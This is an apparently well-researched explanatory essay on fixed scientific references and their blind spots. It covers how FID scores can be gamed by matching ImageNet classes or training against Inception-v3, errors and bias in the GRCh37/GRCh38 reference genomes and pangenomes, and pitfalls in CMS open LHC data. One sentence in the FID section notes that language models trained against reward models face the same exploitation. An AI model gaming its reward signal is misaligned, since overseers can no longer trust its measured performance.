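Inception-v3 expects images of 299 by 299 pixels, so evaluators have to resize theirs. The more software shrinks an image, the wider the patches of pixels it must average over. Otherwise, fine details turn into jagged edges and false patterns, called aliasing. Parmar and colleagues found that the Python library PIL widened its patches but that the TensorFlow and PyTorch functions in common FID programs did not.

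When the same real FFHQ photographs are shrunk with different functions, the FID between the results should be close to zero. In one test, it was 0.64 between two of PIL's methods, and about 4.3 between PIL and either TensorFlow or PyTorch.

A StyleGAN2 face generator scored 2.98 when PIL shrank both the real and the generated images, and 2.75 when PyTorch shrank both. When PIL shrank the real images and PyTorch shrank the generated ones, the score rose to 7.45. For these faces, using the same software for both sets mattered much more than resizing correctly. A mismatch can easily happen if one lab publishes its reference statistics and another lab resizes its own images with different software.

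Compression had an even larger effect. Saving real faces as JPEGs at PIL's default quality gave an FID of about 21 against the uncompressed versions, although people can barely see the difference. At the time, recent methods typically scored within 1 point of each other on FFHQ.

Compressing generated images can also improve their score. A StyleGAN2 trained on JPEG photographs of churches did not fully learn to imitate the traces of compression. When Parmar and colleagues compressed its output, FID fell from 4.00 to 3.48 with no change to the generator. They released a program, clean-fid, that standardises image resizing. Its users can compare scores with each other, but not with older scores from other programs.

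### Matching ImageNet classes

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues studied what Inception-v3's features leave out. A single linear step converts these features into scores for the ImageNet classes. ImageNet has no class for a person or a face, so the network assigns portraits to classes such as "bow tie", "seat belt" and "mortarboard". When the researchers mapped which parts of a portrait influenced FID most, those parts were on average outside the face.

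This suggested that a generator could get a better score by producing images with the right number of seat belts. To test this, the researchers counted how many real images Inception-v3 put in each class, then picked generated images to match those counts. FID fell by 8 to 11% on five datasets.

In a stronger test, the researchers generated 250,000 images and gave each one a probability of selection. They adjusted these probabilities by gradient descent to minimise FID, then used them to draw 50,000 images, leaving the generator unchanged. For faces, FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, a drop that would normally count as a breakthrough. However, visible flaws were about as common among the images with the highest probabilities as among those with the lowest.

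They then measured the same selection of faces with features from other networks:

| Network supplying the features | What it learned from | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet classes | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet classes | −37.0% |
| SwAV | Images without labels | −12.7% |
| CLIP | Images and captions | −4.3% |

The apparent improvement is smaller for networks that have less to do with ImageNet classes. Insensitive features alone do not explain CLIP's small change, because the CLIP-based distance differed by about 40% in another comparison where people could see a difference in quality. A better formula would not have solved the problem either, since the Kernel Inception Distance, which uses Inception-v3 features without assuming a Gaussian, fell by 87.5%.

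The same thing can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN, another face generator, trains against a discriminator built on ImageNet-pretrained weights. It reached about the same FID as StyleGAN2, but its faces were more distorted. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that ImageNet features leaked from the discriminator into the generator. If so, the generator had learned from features much like those used to compute its FID.

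### Comparison with human judgments

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, tested whether FID agrees with human judgments of realism. They generated 100,000 images from each of 41 models, which covered four datasets: small pictures of objects (CIFAR-10), ImageNet, faces and bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants saw one image at a time and judged whether it was real or generated, giving 207,000 answers. A model was rated more realistic the more often participants mistook its images for real ones.

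Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, fooled people most often on three of the datasets and did about as well as GANs on faces. But GANs often had better FID scores. Outside CIFAR-10, none of the common scores based on Inception-v3 correlated strongly with the human results.

Each of these correlations rests on only 8 to 13 models. With eight models, a correlation must reach 0.71 to be statistically significant, so the lack of a strong correlation is weak evidence by itself. Stronger evidence is that features from other networks matched human judgments much better on the same models. Stein and colleagues tried nine networks and recommended DINOv2, one of the label-free networks from the previous section.

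FID also measures variety, whereas the participants judged only realism, so a model that produces realistic but repetitive images could rightly get a bad FID. Stein and colleagues tested this possibility on ImageNet and found that variety did not explain the disagreement. GigaGAN, for example, had a better FID than most diffusion models even though its images were less varied.

### Why researchers still report FID

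Kynkäänniemi and colleagues defend FID for some purposes despite their own findings. A high FID reliably indicates a failed training run, and the score works well for tracking a run's progress. When researchers adjust the settings of one model, a lower FID generally means better images. The paper's evidence for this includes conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models. FID is less reliable for comparing models with different architectures or training methods, since one may match ImageNet classes better for reasons unrelated to quality.

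Similar models often have similar scores, though, and the difference between them may then be due to chance. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained the same ImageNet generator 25 times with different seeds and drew ten sets of images from each copy. FID ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. The standard deviation between copies was about 1.3% of the average score, 3.2 times the variation from drawing new images from one copy. They advise treating any gap below about 2% as inconclusive. That threshold is lenient when each model has been trained only once. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.8%, so it would have to exceed roughly 3.6% to be significant at the usual 5% level.

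Dufour and colleagues report that most papers still give a single FID score from a single trained model, and they attribute FID's dominance partly to a decade of comparable scores. This is a form of lock-in, because a lab that switches to DINOv2 features has to rescore older models to compare them with its own.

Many authors therefore keep FID and add other scores. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) reports FID, the Inception Score, precision (how realistic the images are), recall (how much of the real variety they cover) and a Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* reports eight measures, including all of these. Most of the usual additions also rely on Inception-v3, so they are not independent checks. The DINOv2 distance uses a different network, but *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) finds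 that the behaviour of such a score still depends on the real images used as its reference.

### Optimising against a frozen network

Until recently, researchers optimised FID mostly by trial and error, keeping the changes that lowered it. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) made it the training objective in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*. FID needs tens of thousands of images, far too many to compute gradients through at every step, so they kept running averages of the features' means and covariances over many batches and computed gradients only for the current batch of 1,024 images.

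Their best generator reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet. Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which were not used to compute the reference statistics, score 1.68. A generator whose new images were as good and varied as real photographs should therefore also score about 1.68, so a lower score is not evidence of greater realism. Several other recent generators had already scored below 1.68.

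Yang and colleagues also trained copies of one smaller generator against different networks. The last column below shows each copy's distance on CLIP features, as a multiple of the distance for real validation images. None of the copies was trained against CLIP.

| Network in the training objective | FID | CLIP distance |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 23.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 21.1 |
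| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.8 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 7.71 | 10.8 |
| SigLIP 2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 9.8 |

Training against Inception-v3 cut FID by three-quarters but the CLIP distance by only a tenth. Training against any one of DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP 2 made FID worse but greatly improved the CLIP distance. CLIP is not a neutral measure for SigLIP 2, since both models learned from captions, but training against MAE, which learned without captions, also improved the CLIP distance far more than training against Inception-v3 did. Yang and colleagues thought the copies with worse FIDs produced objects with better structure.

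Optimising FID somewhat improved the original generator's images. To see how far they could push the scores without improving the images, Yang and colleagues trained another copy of the generator on Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times higher. This copy reached an FID of 2.09, better than the original's 3.31, and an Inception Score of 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, but its images had unnatural colours and obvious flaws.

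A frozen network is a convenient standard because it gives everyone the same output for the same image, but this also makes it a fixed target. A flaw that doesn't affect the network's features doesn't worsen a generator's score, so people who optimise against the network's output end up exploiting its blind spots. Even without intending to, a lab that keeps only the changes that lower FID will keep some that exploit these blind spots, though more slowly than a lab that trains on FID directly. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, and it also affects language models trained against reward models.

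Yang and colleagues propose averaging the distances from six networks, which makes it harder to exploit the weaknesses of any one of them. They warn that people could learn to exploit the average too, so they also asked 17 participants to compare sets of images. Their strongest generator in that test had an FID of 0.77, less than half that of real photographs, but the participants still preferred the real photographs.

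## The human reference genome

Geneticists also compare new data with one fixed reference genome, a long string of the letters A, C, G and T that represents the DNA of a species. The current official version for humans, GRCh38, came out in December 2013 and has about 3.1 billion letters, or bases. Its predecessor, GRCh37, dates from 2009, and many laboratories still use it. The Genome Reference Consortium (GRC), an international group, produced both.

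### From short reads to variants

Most sequencing machines read DNA in fragments of 50 to 300 bases, known as short reads. One person's genome yields hundreds of millions of them in no particular order, and software processes them in three steps:

1. An aligner finds the place in the reference that best matches each read. It also gives the match a mapping quality, which is zero if the read fits two places equally well.
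2. A variant caller examines all the reads that cover each position. Where enough of them differ from the reference, it records a variant. It usually ignores or discounts reads with a mapping quality of zero, because they may belong somewhere else.
3. Annotation programs look up each variant in databases to find which gene it affects, how common it is and whether anyone has linked it to a disease.

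The output normally lists only differences from the reference, so it has a few million entries instead of three billion.

The third step works only if everyone numbers the bases the same way. Schneider, Graves-Lindsay and colleagues point out in *Evaluation of GRCh38 and de novo haploid genome assemblies* that the reference is a coordinate system for biological knowledge as well as a target for alignment. Coordinates are valid for only one version of the reference. For example, one base that affects blood clotting is number 169,519,049 on chromosome 1 in GRCh37 and number 169,549,811 in GRCh38. Anyone who looks up the old number in the new version gets a different base, about 31,000 positions away.

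### A patchwork of donors

GRCh38 combines pieces of DNA sequence from more than 20 people rather than averaging their genomes. About 70% of the sequence comes from one anonymous man, who probably had both African and European ancestors. He is known by the name of his DNA library, RP11. A library is a collection of bacteria that each carry a copied piece, or clone, of a donor's DNA. About 93% of GRCh38 comes from 11 libraries.

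This was a sensible way to build a genome with the technology of the time. The sequencing method of the 1990s was accurate but read fewer than 1,000 bases at once, and the human genome is full of repeated sequences much longer than that. With clones of more than 150,000 bases, scientists could assemble each clone separately and then use chromosome maps to put the clones in order. Each clone also came from only one of the donor's two copies of a chromosome, so its sequence did not mix the two. Taking most clones from one good library reduced the number of joins between different people's DNA.

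The method still held up in 2017, when Schneider and colleagues compared GRCh38 with newer genomes that software had assembled from much longer reads. The new assemblies had long unbroken stretches and few errors overall, but they merged more near-identical genes than GRCh38 did and contained more small errors that disrupted protein-coding sequences. GRCh38 still represented genes and complex regions best.

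Joins between clones caused errors. In GRCh37, clones from two incompatible versions of a region on chromosome 10 sat side by side, which created a false gap and a false second copy of a stretch containing two genes. For GRCh38, the GRC removed three clones, about 200,000 bases in all.

A less visible problem is that the main donor's rare variants became the standard. The GRC checked about 17,600 places where the base in GRCh37 looked like a mistake, often because nobody in the first phase of the 1000 Genomes Project, an international catalogue of human variation, had it. About two-thirds of these places were in clones from RP11. Schneider and colleagues examined new sequencing data from the same man and found that he did have the odd base at 80% of the suspect single bases, on one of his two chromosome copies. The GRC kept those bases so that each clone would remain a true piece of somebody's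 DNA. As a result, almost everyone else appears to have a variant at thousands of positions.

### Reference bias

Reference bias is the tendency to miss sequences that differ from the reference. Suppose a person has the reference base on one copy of a chromosome and a different base on the other. The sequencing machine produces about equal numbers of reads from each copy. But reads with the different base already have one mismatch, and if they also contain a sequencing error or another variant nearby, the aligner may reject them or place them elsewhere in the genome.

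Let $r$ be the number of non-reference reads that align correctly for every reference read that does. The non-reference share of the aligned reads is then

$$\frac{r}{1+r}$$

Without bias, $r = 1$ and the share is 0.5. If $r = 0.6$, the share is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375.

For example, suppose a program reports a variant only if at least 5 of 20 aligned reads show it. By chance alone, it would miss 0.6% of variants with a true share of 0.5. With a true share of 0.375, it would miss 7.9%, about 13 times as many.

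Deeper sequencing would help in this example because the expected share, 0.375, is above the one-quarter threshold. But if $r$ is below one-third, the expected share is below one-quarter, and more reads make the program more likely to miss the variant. This is a shared error of the kind described in the first section.

The bias is worst for structural variants, which are differences of 50 bases or more. If a person has 5,000 bases that the reference lacks, reads from the middle of the insertion have no correct place to align, and $r$ is close to zero. *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics and telomere-to-telomere genome references* (Folland, Monahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that short-read studies have missed more than two-thirds of structural variants because GRCh37 and GRCh38 do not contain the alternative versions.

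A reference can also hide a variant by containing it. Factor V Leiden, the variant whose two coordinates appear above, is a single-base change in the gene F5 that raises the risk of blood clots. *Laboratory considerations for GRCh37 to GRCh38 reference genome transition* (Aggarwal, Guha and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the technical problems of changing references, because GRCh37 has the risk allele, T, at this position and GRCh38 has the common allele, C.

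GRCh37 contains the risk allele, so a pipeline that reports only differences from the reference reports nothing at this position for a person with two copies of it. For a person with one copy, the pipeline reports the harmless C as the variant. Most people have no copies of the risk allele, so they appear to have two copies of a variant.

A laboratory that knows about the problem can write an exception into its software, but the exception will be wrong once the laboratory moves to GRCh38. GRCh38 also did not remove every such case. Aggarwal and colleagues note that at some other positions, the GRCh38 reference base is now the one that raises a risk or changes the response to a drug.

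### The missing U2AF1 mutations

GRCh38 also introduced errors that GRCh37 did not have. One of them hid mutations in U2AF1, a gene that helps cells process RNA and is often mutated in blood cancers. Miller, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to Detect Mutations in U2AF1 due to Changes in the GRCh38 Reference Sequence*, discovered the problem while sequencing selected genes in bone marrow from 120 patients. Of these, 38 turned out to have a myelodysplastic syndrome, in which the marrow makes defective blood cells, or a related disease. Earlier studies had found U2AF1 mutations in nearly 10% of such patients, which would be about four of the 38, but Miller and colleagues found two.

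That was weak evidence of a fault, because a group of 38 patients will have two or fewer mutations about a quarter of the time if the true rate is 10%. But the two mutations the researchers found were also covered by unusually few reads, an average of 204 compared with a median of 1,337 for the whole set of genes. The researchers then inspected the alignments by eye and found that most reads had a mapping quality of zero across a region of 150,000 bases, which contains U2AF1 and three other genes.

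The cause was a single clone that the GRC had wrongly added to the short arm of chromosome 21 while preparing GRCh38. The clone duplicated the U2AF1 region with 99.0% identity, so the aligner had two possible places for almost every read from the gene. It split the reads between them and marked them as ambiguous, and the variant caller then discounted them.

The two copies are 99.0% identical. If their differences were evenly spread, a 150-base read would contain one or two of them, and the aligner could usually have placed it. But the median number of usable reads over the gene's coding segments was only 0.3, compared with 1,381 in GRCh37, which lacks the false copy, so the two copies must be almost identical in those segments.

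Miller and colleagues repaired the reference by masking the false copy, replacing each of its bases with N, the letter for an unknown base, so that no read could align to it. The sequence stayed the same length, so every other base kept its coordinate. When they realigned the same reads, the median rose from 0.3 to 1,195 and a third patient's mutation appeared.

Miller and colleagues then looked for the same fault in public data. A study of acute myeloid leukaemia, using the older GRCh36, had reported U2AF1 mutations in six patients. The Genomic Data Commons, a database run by the US National Cancer Institute, later realigned those patients' reads to GRCh38 and searched them with four variant callers, none of which found a U2AF1 mutation in any of the six. One patient's data had no reads from the gene, for an unrelated reason. For the other five, Miller and colleagues' own software also found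 no U2AF1 mutations with the ordinary GRCh38, but it found all five with the masked version.

The agreement between the four variant callers meant little, because all four worked from the same alignments.

False negatives of this kind are hard to notice because a missed mutation looks exactly like a healthy gene, whereas a false positive gives a laboratory something to check. Miller and colleagues became suspicious because studies that did not depend on GRCh38 had shown them roughly how many mutations to expect. If everyone had switched to GRCh38 as soon as it came out, the expected rate might have been too low as well. Some earlier leukaemia studies avoided the error because adoption was slow, and they provided a correct figure for comparison.

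The consequences go beyond research, because U2AF1 mutations help doctors predict how a patient's disease will develop. In 2022, Miller and colleagues thought large cancer databases, including the Genomic Data Commons, were probably still missing many of these mutations.

### Repairs that keep the coordinates

The GRC left the false copy in place because deleting it would have renumbered most of chromosome 21. Instead, it published a list of regions for users to mask themselves, including this one. Miller and colleagues recommend masking because the masked and unmasked versions share coordinates and are therefore otherwise interchangeable. However, anyone who downloads the ordinary GRCh38 without knowing about the list still gets the false copy.

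Masking an extra copy of a sequence in the reference is right only if the copy is an error. If the copy is real, masking it makes its reads align to the first copy, where the differences between the two look like variants. It can be hard to tell whether a copy is real.

Schneider and colleagues, who had built GRCh38, encountered this in 2017 with KCNE1, a gene involved in heart rhythm. They noticed that a possibly harmful variant in the gene matched more than one place in GRCh38. They thought GRCh38 had improved on GRCh37 by adding a real second copy, and warned that reads aligned to GRCh37 might therefore be in the wrong place. Aggarwal and colleagues now list KCNE1 among the false duplications in GRCh38 and advise laboratories to mask it.

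The GRC also issues patches, which are corrected sequences supplied separately from the chromosomes so that the numbering doesn't change. GRCh38 has 164 patches that fix errors, but most software can't handle several versions of one region, and few people use the patches. Folland and colleagues compare seven versions of GRCh38 distributed for genomic analysis, and only one includes the patches. The versions also differ in whether they contain alternative forms of highly variable regions and "decoy" sequences that catch stray reads. If a paper gives only the name GRCh38, readers therefore can't tell exactly which sequence the researchers used, much as the name Inception-v3 didn't identify one set of weights.

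### Why laboratories stayed with GRCh37

Lansdon, Cadieux-Dion and colleagues (2021) sent a survey to 71 clinical laboratories for *Factors Affecting Migration to GRCh38 in Laboratories Performing Clinical Next-Generation Sequencing* and got 28 usable replies. More than seven years after GRCh38 was released, only two laboratories had moved to it completely. Of the 26 that still used GRCh37, 15 had no plans to move. Half of the 28 thought the benefits did not justify the time and money, and 12 had too few staff. The exact shares are uncertain because 43 laboratories are missing from the results, but reluctance was clearly common.

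A laboratory's decision to switch to GRCh38 also depended on what others used, a typical case of lock-in. To judge whether a variant might cause a rare disease, geneticists check how common it is in healthy people, often in the gnomAD database. gnomAD had no data aligned to GRCh38 until late 2019, and moving it meant reprocessing a huge number of genomes.

By 2025, the same forces favoured GRCh38. Aggarwal and colleagues note that gnomAD's recent version uses GRCh38 coordinates and has about five times as many genomes as earlier ones. The standard gene descriptions that many laboratories now want to adopt also use GRCh38 coordinates. As these resources grow, GRCh38 will become harder to leave too.

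The advice from Aggarwal and colleagues is a voluntary bulletin of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG). Clinical laboratories normally test new software on variants that matter for diagnosis. When the reference changes, the bulletin suggests comparing all the variants that the old and new pipelines report, before any filtering, and investigating the discrepancies. Some problems will be systematic, but others may affect only rare cases, so laboratories should keep watching for them after the switch.

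The broad comparison makes sense because a new reference can also change how reads align to regions that were not edited, and a laboratory that tested only the edited regions would miss this. Schneider and colleagues examined read pairs that had aligned uniquely but imperfectly to unchanged parts of GRCh37. In GRCh38, 4.2% of them aligned to a different place, often because GRCh38 included a newly added sequence that matched them better.

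The bulletin also says that laboratories may have to support both references "potentially indefinitely" after switching. A patient's sister may come in for testing years after the patient's own report, or a doctor may ask for an old result to be reanalysed. Liftover tools convert coordinates between versions, but the bulletin advises laboratories to validate them first and to confirm important variants with a second tool.

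### Complete genomes

GRCh38 left about 8% of the genome unresolved, mostly highly repetitive regions. The Telomere-to-Telomere (T2T) consortium filled these gaps in 2022 with a genome called T2T-CHM13. The consortium used machines that read tens of thousands of bases or more at a time. The DNA came from an abnormal pregnancy in which both copies of each chromosome were practically identical, so the consortium had to reconstruct only one version of each.

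T2T-CHM13 adds almost 200 million bases. Folland and colleagues report that it revealed more than two million variants in previously inaccessible regions and improved accuracy in 622 medically relevant genes. Studies have also used it to help locate the breakpoints of chromosome rearrangements in regions missing from GRCh38. But doctors had already found those rearrangements by other means, so these studies did not show that the new reference leads to new diagnoses.

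T2T-CHM13 is complete, but it is still a single genome, so it does not remove reference bias. If a person has an insertion that CHM13 lacks, sequencing reads from that insertion will still be hard to align.

A second complete genome, T2T-HG002, appeared in August 2026 in a set of 12 papers, according to *迄今最全质量最高的人类基因组序列构建完成* (Zhang, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper. It contains the full set of chromosomes inherited from each parent. HG002 is a man whose cells many laboratories use for testing, which makes his finished genome especially useful for checking their results.

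The Human Pangenome Reference Consortium had already used HG002 to check its own quality estimates. It reassembled the genome from about as much data as it had for other people. Its usual method gave an estimate of one error per 263,000 bases, whereas comparing the new assembly directly with the finished sequence gave one per 126,000. The consortium considers these estimates a good match, but the difference suggests that the usual method may find only about half the errors.

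### The pangenome

A pangenome combines many people's genomes in one reference, usually as a graph. Each node is a stretch of sequence, and each haplotype (a person's copy of a chromosome) is a path through the nodes. If some people have GATTACA at a certain place and others have GATCACA, the graph has one node for GAT, then a fork with T on one branch and C on the other, then one node for ACA. A read with either version matches the graph perfectly, which brings $r$ back towards 1.

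The consortium released a first draft in 2023, with 94 haplotypes from 47 people. *A draft human pangenome reference* (2023) reports that the draft adds 119 million bases to GRCh38. Using it to analyse short reads reduced errors in small variants by 34% and roughly doubled the number of structural variants found per haplotype. The second release followed in May 2025 with 232 people, according to the consortium's announcement, *HPRC Data Release 2* (2025).

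In *HPRC2*, Lucas, Hebbar and colleagues (2026) describe and test the second release, using 460 haplotypes. They chose most of the new people with an algorithm that repeatedly picked whoever would add the most common variants still missing. They then checked the result against about 440,000 genomes from All of Us, a US health study.

| | Release 1 | Release 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variants present in at least 1% of chromosome copies that the pangenome covers | 91.9% | 99.4% |
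| Variants present in at least 0.1% that it covers | 62% | 83% |
| Regions per haplotype that are structurally unreliable | 6.9% | 3.1% |
| Bases per error (estimated) | 175,000 | 350,000 |

The 99.4% counts only small variants that short reads can detect, so it leaves out much of the variation for which people want a pangenome. It also describes only the people in All of Us. Lucas and colleagues say that the figures do not cover populations poorly represented in their sources, particularly in Oceania and in East, Central and Southern Africa. About a third of the centromeres, the repetitive regions near the middle of chromosomes, are still incomplete or contain suspected errors.

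The evidence for better variant calling is stronger. Lucas and colleagues used closely comparable software to analyse reads from several sequencing technologies, once with GRCh38 alone and once with the pangenome. The pangenome reduced errors in small variants by 36 to 52%, depending on the technology. For single-base variants, the reduction was 50 to 68%.

Adding more haplotypes does not improve the graph everywhere. In tandem repeats, where a short sequence occurs many times in a row, a higher proportion of structural variants were false in the second release's graph than in the first's. Lucas and colleagues suspect that the extra haplotypes made these already complicated regions harder to represent.

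The benefit to patients is less clear. Folland and colleagues review a study in which a pangenome led to one new diagnosis among 287 children and adults with rare childhood diseases. Another study found diagnoses for nine of 33 Korean families, but the researchers had also switched from short to long reads, so nobody can say how much the pangenome contributed.

A pangenome still depends on its makers' choices, starting with whose genomes to include. Other groups have built Arab, Emirati, Pacific Islander and Chinese pangenomes, which contain sequences missing from the consortium's first draft. *1,116 Genomes Mapped to Reveal Hidden Human DNA Variation* (Toshniwal Paharia, 2026) describes the latest Chinese one, in which highly repetitive regions are still a problem. These pangenomes reduce bias for the people they represent, but a laboratory with patients of many backgrounds must choose between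 references or combine them.

The consortium's main graphs have a preferred genome. The software starts from one linear reference, either GRCh38 or T2T-CHM13, and adds the other haplotypes to it. Lucas and colleagues also provide alignments that compare genomes directly with each other, without using any of them as the reference.

### What geneticists use in late 2026

The third release is meant to be the stable one. In its *Release Timeline*, the Human Pangenome Reference Consortium planned it for summer 2026, with more than 350 people and complete chromosomes. In late July, Lucas and colleagues still described this phase as future work. The American Society of Human Genetics (2026) then scheduled a workshop on Release 3 and its data for October 24, which suggests that the release was ready or nearly ready by then.

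Most work still relies on a linear reference, for good reasons. A linear position is a chromosome and a number, which fits easily into a database, a medical report or an email to another laboratory. In a graph, a variant may lie inside an insertion that only some people have, so it has no position on the reference chromosome. Decades of annotations use linear coordinates, as do most of the programs that read them. Folland and colleagues list widely used tools for rare diseases that don't even support T2T-CHM13, which is also linear. Geneticists would also need training to interpret graphs correctly.

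A May 2026 review describes GRCh37 and GRCh38 as still widely used, and the uptake of T2T-CHM13 in rare disease research as limited. It gives no percentages, so it is hard to tell how many clinical laboratories have switched reference genomes since the 2021 survey.

But more people use pangenomes than these descriptions suggest. In *Choose your reference wisely*, Phillippy (2025), a researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, calls the idea of a single reference genome outdated. When scientists say the pangenome is not for them, Phillippy replies that they are already using it. DRAGEN, a popular program from the sequencing company Illumina, uses a pangenome graph to find variants, but its users don't have to work with the graph themselves.

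The usual compromise is to align reads to the pangenome and then translate the results back into GRCh38 coordinates. Lucas and colleagues did this in the tests that cut errors by 36 to 52%, so laboratories can get much of the benefit without changing coordinates. As with masking, only the sequences used for alignment change. A similar method aligns reads to T2T-CHM13 and then moves the alignments to GRCh38, which identifies variants more accurately than aligning to GRCh38 directly.

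The translation loses variants that have no position in GRCh38. In Lucas and colleagues' data, a typical person has about 143,000 of these. They make up only 2.6% of the total but include nearly 12% of the person's structural variants. One of their proposed solutions keeps the linear chromosomes and adds the missing sequences as extra pieces with their own coordinates. In a trial with short reads, this recovered only a minority of the missing variants, and they expect that finding the rest will require long reads.

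Phillippy expects geneticists eventually to reverse the procedure by assembling each patient's complete genome first, then transferring annotations to it from existing databases. Zhang puts the current cost of a highly complete personal genome at about $5,000. Many of the annotations are still stored under GRCh37 or GRCh38 coordinates, so even this approach would need reliable translation from the old references.

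## Open collision data from the Large Hadron Collider

Particle physicists have shared something closer to raw data than model weights or an assembled genome. In November 2014, the CMS collaboration, which runs one of the large detectors at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's accelerator near Geneva, released about half of the proton collisions it had recorded in 2010. Until then, only members of the collaboration could use its data. Tripathee, Xue and colleagues (2017) published the first outside analysis of the release, *Jet Substructure Studies with CMS Open Data*, and knew of no earlier case in which a particle physics experiment had made research-grade collision data public.

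CMS software had already turned the detector's electrical signals into lists of probable particles, with an energy and a direction for each, but only that software could read the files. Lassila-Perini, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *Using CMS Open Data in research*, put its length at more than five million lines of code, and the version that suited the 2010 data ran only on an outdated operating system. CMS therefore supplied a virtual machine, a program that imitates a complete older computer, with the necessary software installed.

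Users still had to understand what the files contained. The files often hold several versions of the same object, and one signal can appear in both the list of muons and the list of electrons. The instructions were scattered over web pages, theses and code repositories, some of them closed to outsiders. CMS staff knew that the documentation was incomplete. The getting-started page had the subtitle "Nice! But how do I analyse these data?", according to CERN's *CMS Open data in use*.

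### Jets, triggers and detector response

The LHC makes protons collide at nearly the speed of light. Quarks and gluons, the particles inside protons, often fly out of the collision, but they can't exist on their own. Each one turns into a jet, a narrow spray of typically 10 to 30 particles. Physicists describe a jet's strength by its transverse momentum, the momentum at right angles to the beam, measured in GeV (billions of electronvolts).

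Collisions happen too often for CMS to store them all, so triggers decide within moments which ones to keep. Some kinds of collision are so common that a trigger keeps only a fraction of them. A trigger that keeps one in 100 has a prescale of 100, and each collision it records must count as 100 in the analysis.

Trigger names can be misleading. Thaler, in *The Future of Particle Physics is "Open"*, gives the example of HLT_Jet70U. It seems to select jets above 70 GeV, but the U stands for "uncalibrated", and the trigger catches nearly every jet only above 150 GeV. A user who included jets between 70 and 150 GeV would see too few, because the trigger misses some of them.

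Detector response is the relationship between what happened in a collision and what the detector recorded. Detectors blur energies and angles, miss some particles, merge others, and occasionally produce nonsensical readings. In 2010, the protons collided with a total energy of 7 TeV, but Thaler's group found a collision in the files with more than 10 TeV, which would violate the conservation of energy. It failed CMS's recommended quality checks, so it was almost certainly a glitch.

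### From 20 million collisions to 769,000

Jesse Thaler, a theorist at MIT, downloaded the virtual machine soon after the release and put together a team of five, none of them experimentalists, to study how jets split. Their method, soft drop, works backwards through a jet's splits, dividing the jet into two branches. If one branch has less than 10% of their combined transverse momentum, the method discards it and divides the other. It stops at the first split where both branches have at least 10%. The theory of the strong force predicts how evenly these two branches should share the momentum.

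Tripathee and colleagues used the part of the release that CMS had selected with jet triggers, which came in 1,664 files totalling 2 terabytes. Processing all of it took two weeks on one computer. They copied what they needed into a simple text format and then removed unsuitable collisions step by step:

| Step | Collisions left |
|---|---|
| All collisions in the jet dataset | 20,022,826 |
| Recorded while the detector was working properly ("validated runs") | 16,341,187 |
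| The right trigger fired for the strongest jet | 894,366 |
| The strongest jet passes basic quality checks | 843,129 |
| CMS's version of the jet matches the team's own reconstruction | 843,128 |
| The jet lies in the central region, where CMS can track charged particles | 768,687 |

The trigger step removed about 95% of the validated collisions, mostly because their strongest jet was below 85 GeV. To find out where each trigger became reliable, the team compared its jets with those from the next lower trigger, and assigned one trigger to each range of momentum. (Above 250 GeV they needed two, because one of them was not active for the whole period.)

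The recorded counts have to be corrected for the prescales. The data contain 33,375 collisions with a strongest jet between 85 and 115 GeV, and 212,627 with one above 250 GeV, about six times as many. The trigger for the lower range had an average prescale of 851.5, so its 33,375 collisions stand for about 28 million, while the triggers for the upper range kept everything. After correction, collisions in the lower range are more than 130 times as common as those in the upper range.

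### The luminosity error

Integrated luminosity, given in inverse picobarns, measures how much opportunity for collisions the detector had over a period. Multiplying it by a process's cross-section, which measures in picobarns how likely the process is, gives the expected number of events.

The released files record a luminosity for each short block of data-taking. When Tripathee and colleagues added these up, they got 309.5 inverse picobarns, while the official figure for the same period was 31.8. They concluded that the ratio was probably close to ten by coincidence. The files did not contain enough information to calculate the luminosity, a known limitation that the team learned about only after trying.

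Suppose a user had counted 3,180 events of some kind. The official luminosity gives a cross-section of 100 picobarns, but the luminosity from the files gives about 10, so everybody who trusted the files would have got the same wrong answer. Plotting the luminosity would not have revealed the problem, because its rise over the autumn of 2010 had the right shape and only the scale was wrong. Tripathee and colleagues studied the proportions of different kinds of jets, which don't depend on the total luminosity, so their results were unaffected.

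### Agreement that might be an accident

The team compared the CMS jets with a theoretical calculation and with three event generators (Pythia, Herwig and Sherpa), which are programs that simulate collisions. One of the generators' inputs is how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum, which physicists take from the fitted functions described in the next section. The agreement was rather good, but the comparison had a serious gap because the predictions didn't include the detector's effects on the CMS data.

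If $t_j$ is the true number of jets in category $j$, and $R_{ij}$ is the share of them that the detector records in category $i$, the recorded number in category $i$ is

$$m_i = \sum_j R_{ij}\, t_j$$

Experimentalists estimate $R$ by simulating collisions with known contents, running them through a detailed model of the detector, and examining the output. They can then correct the data for the detector's effects or apply those effects to the theoretical prediction. The 2010 release did not include simulated data, so Tripathee and colleagues had to compare $m$ directly with a prediction of $t$.

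As a made-up example, suppose 60% of jets are narrow and 40% are wide, but the detector records one in ten narrow jets as wide. The data will then show 54% narrow and 46% wide. Compared with this data, a theory that correctly predicts 60% narrow jets will appear to be six points off, while one that wrongly predicts 54% will appear to be perfect.

Without $R$, the team also could not estimate the systematic uncertainty, which is the possible size of errors that push all the measurements the same way and don't shrink with more data. The error bars in their plots cover only random variation. They wrote that they could not say whether the good agreement was "robust or merely accidental".

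They could have gotten around this by running the full CMS detector simulation themselves, but they lacked the computing power. They tried Delphes, a much faster program that roughly imitates a detector, but found that its standard settings for CMS blurred the inside of a jet too much to be useful.

### Charged tracks as a partial check

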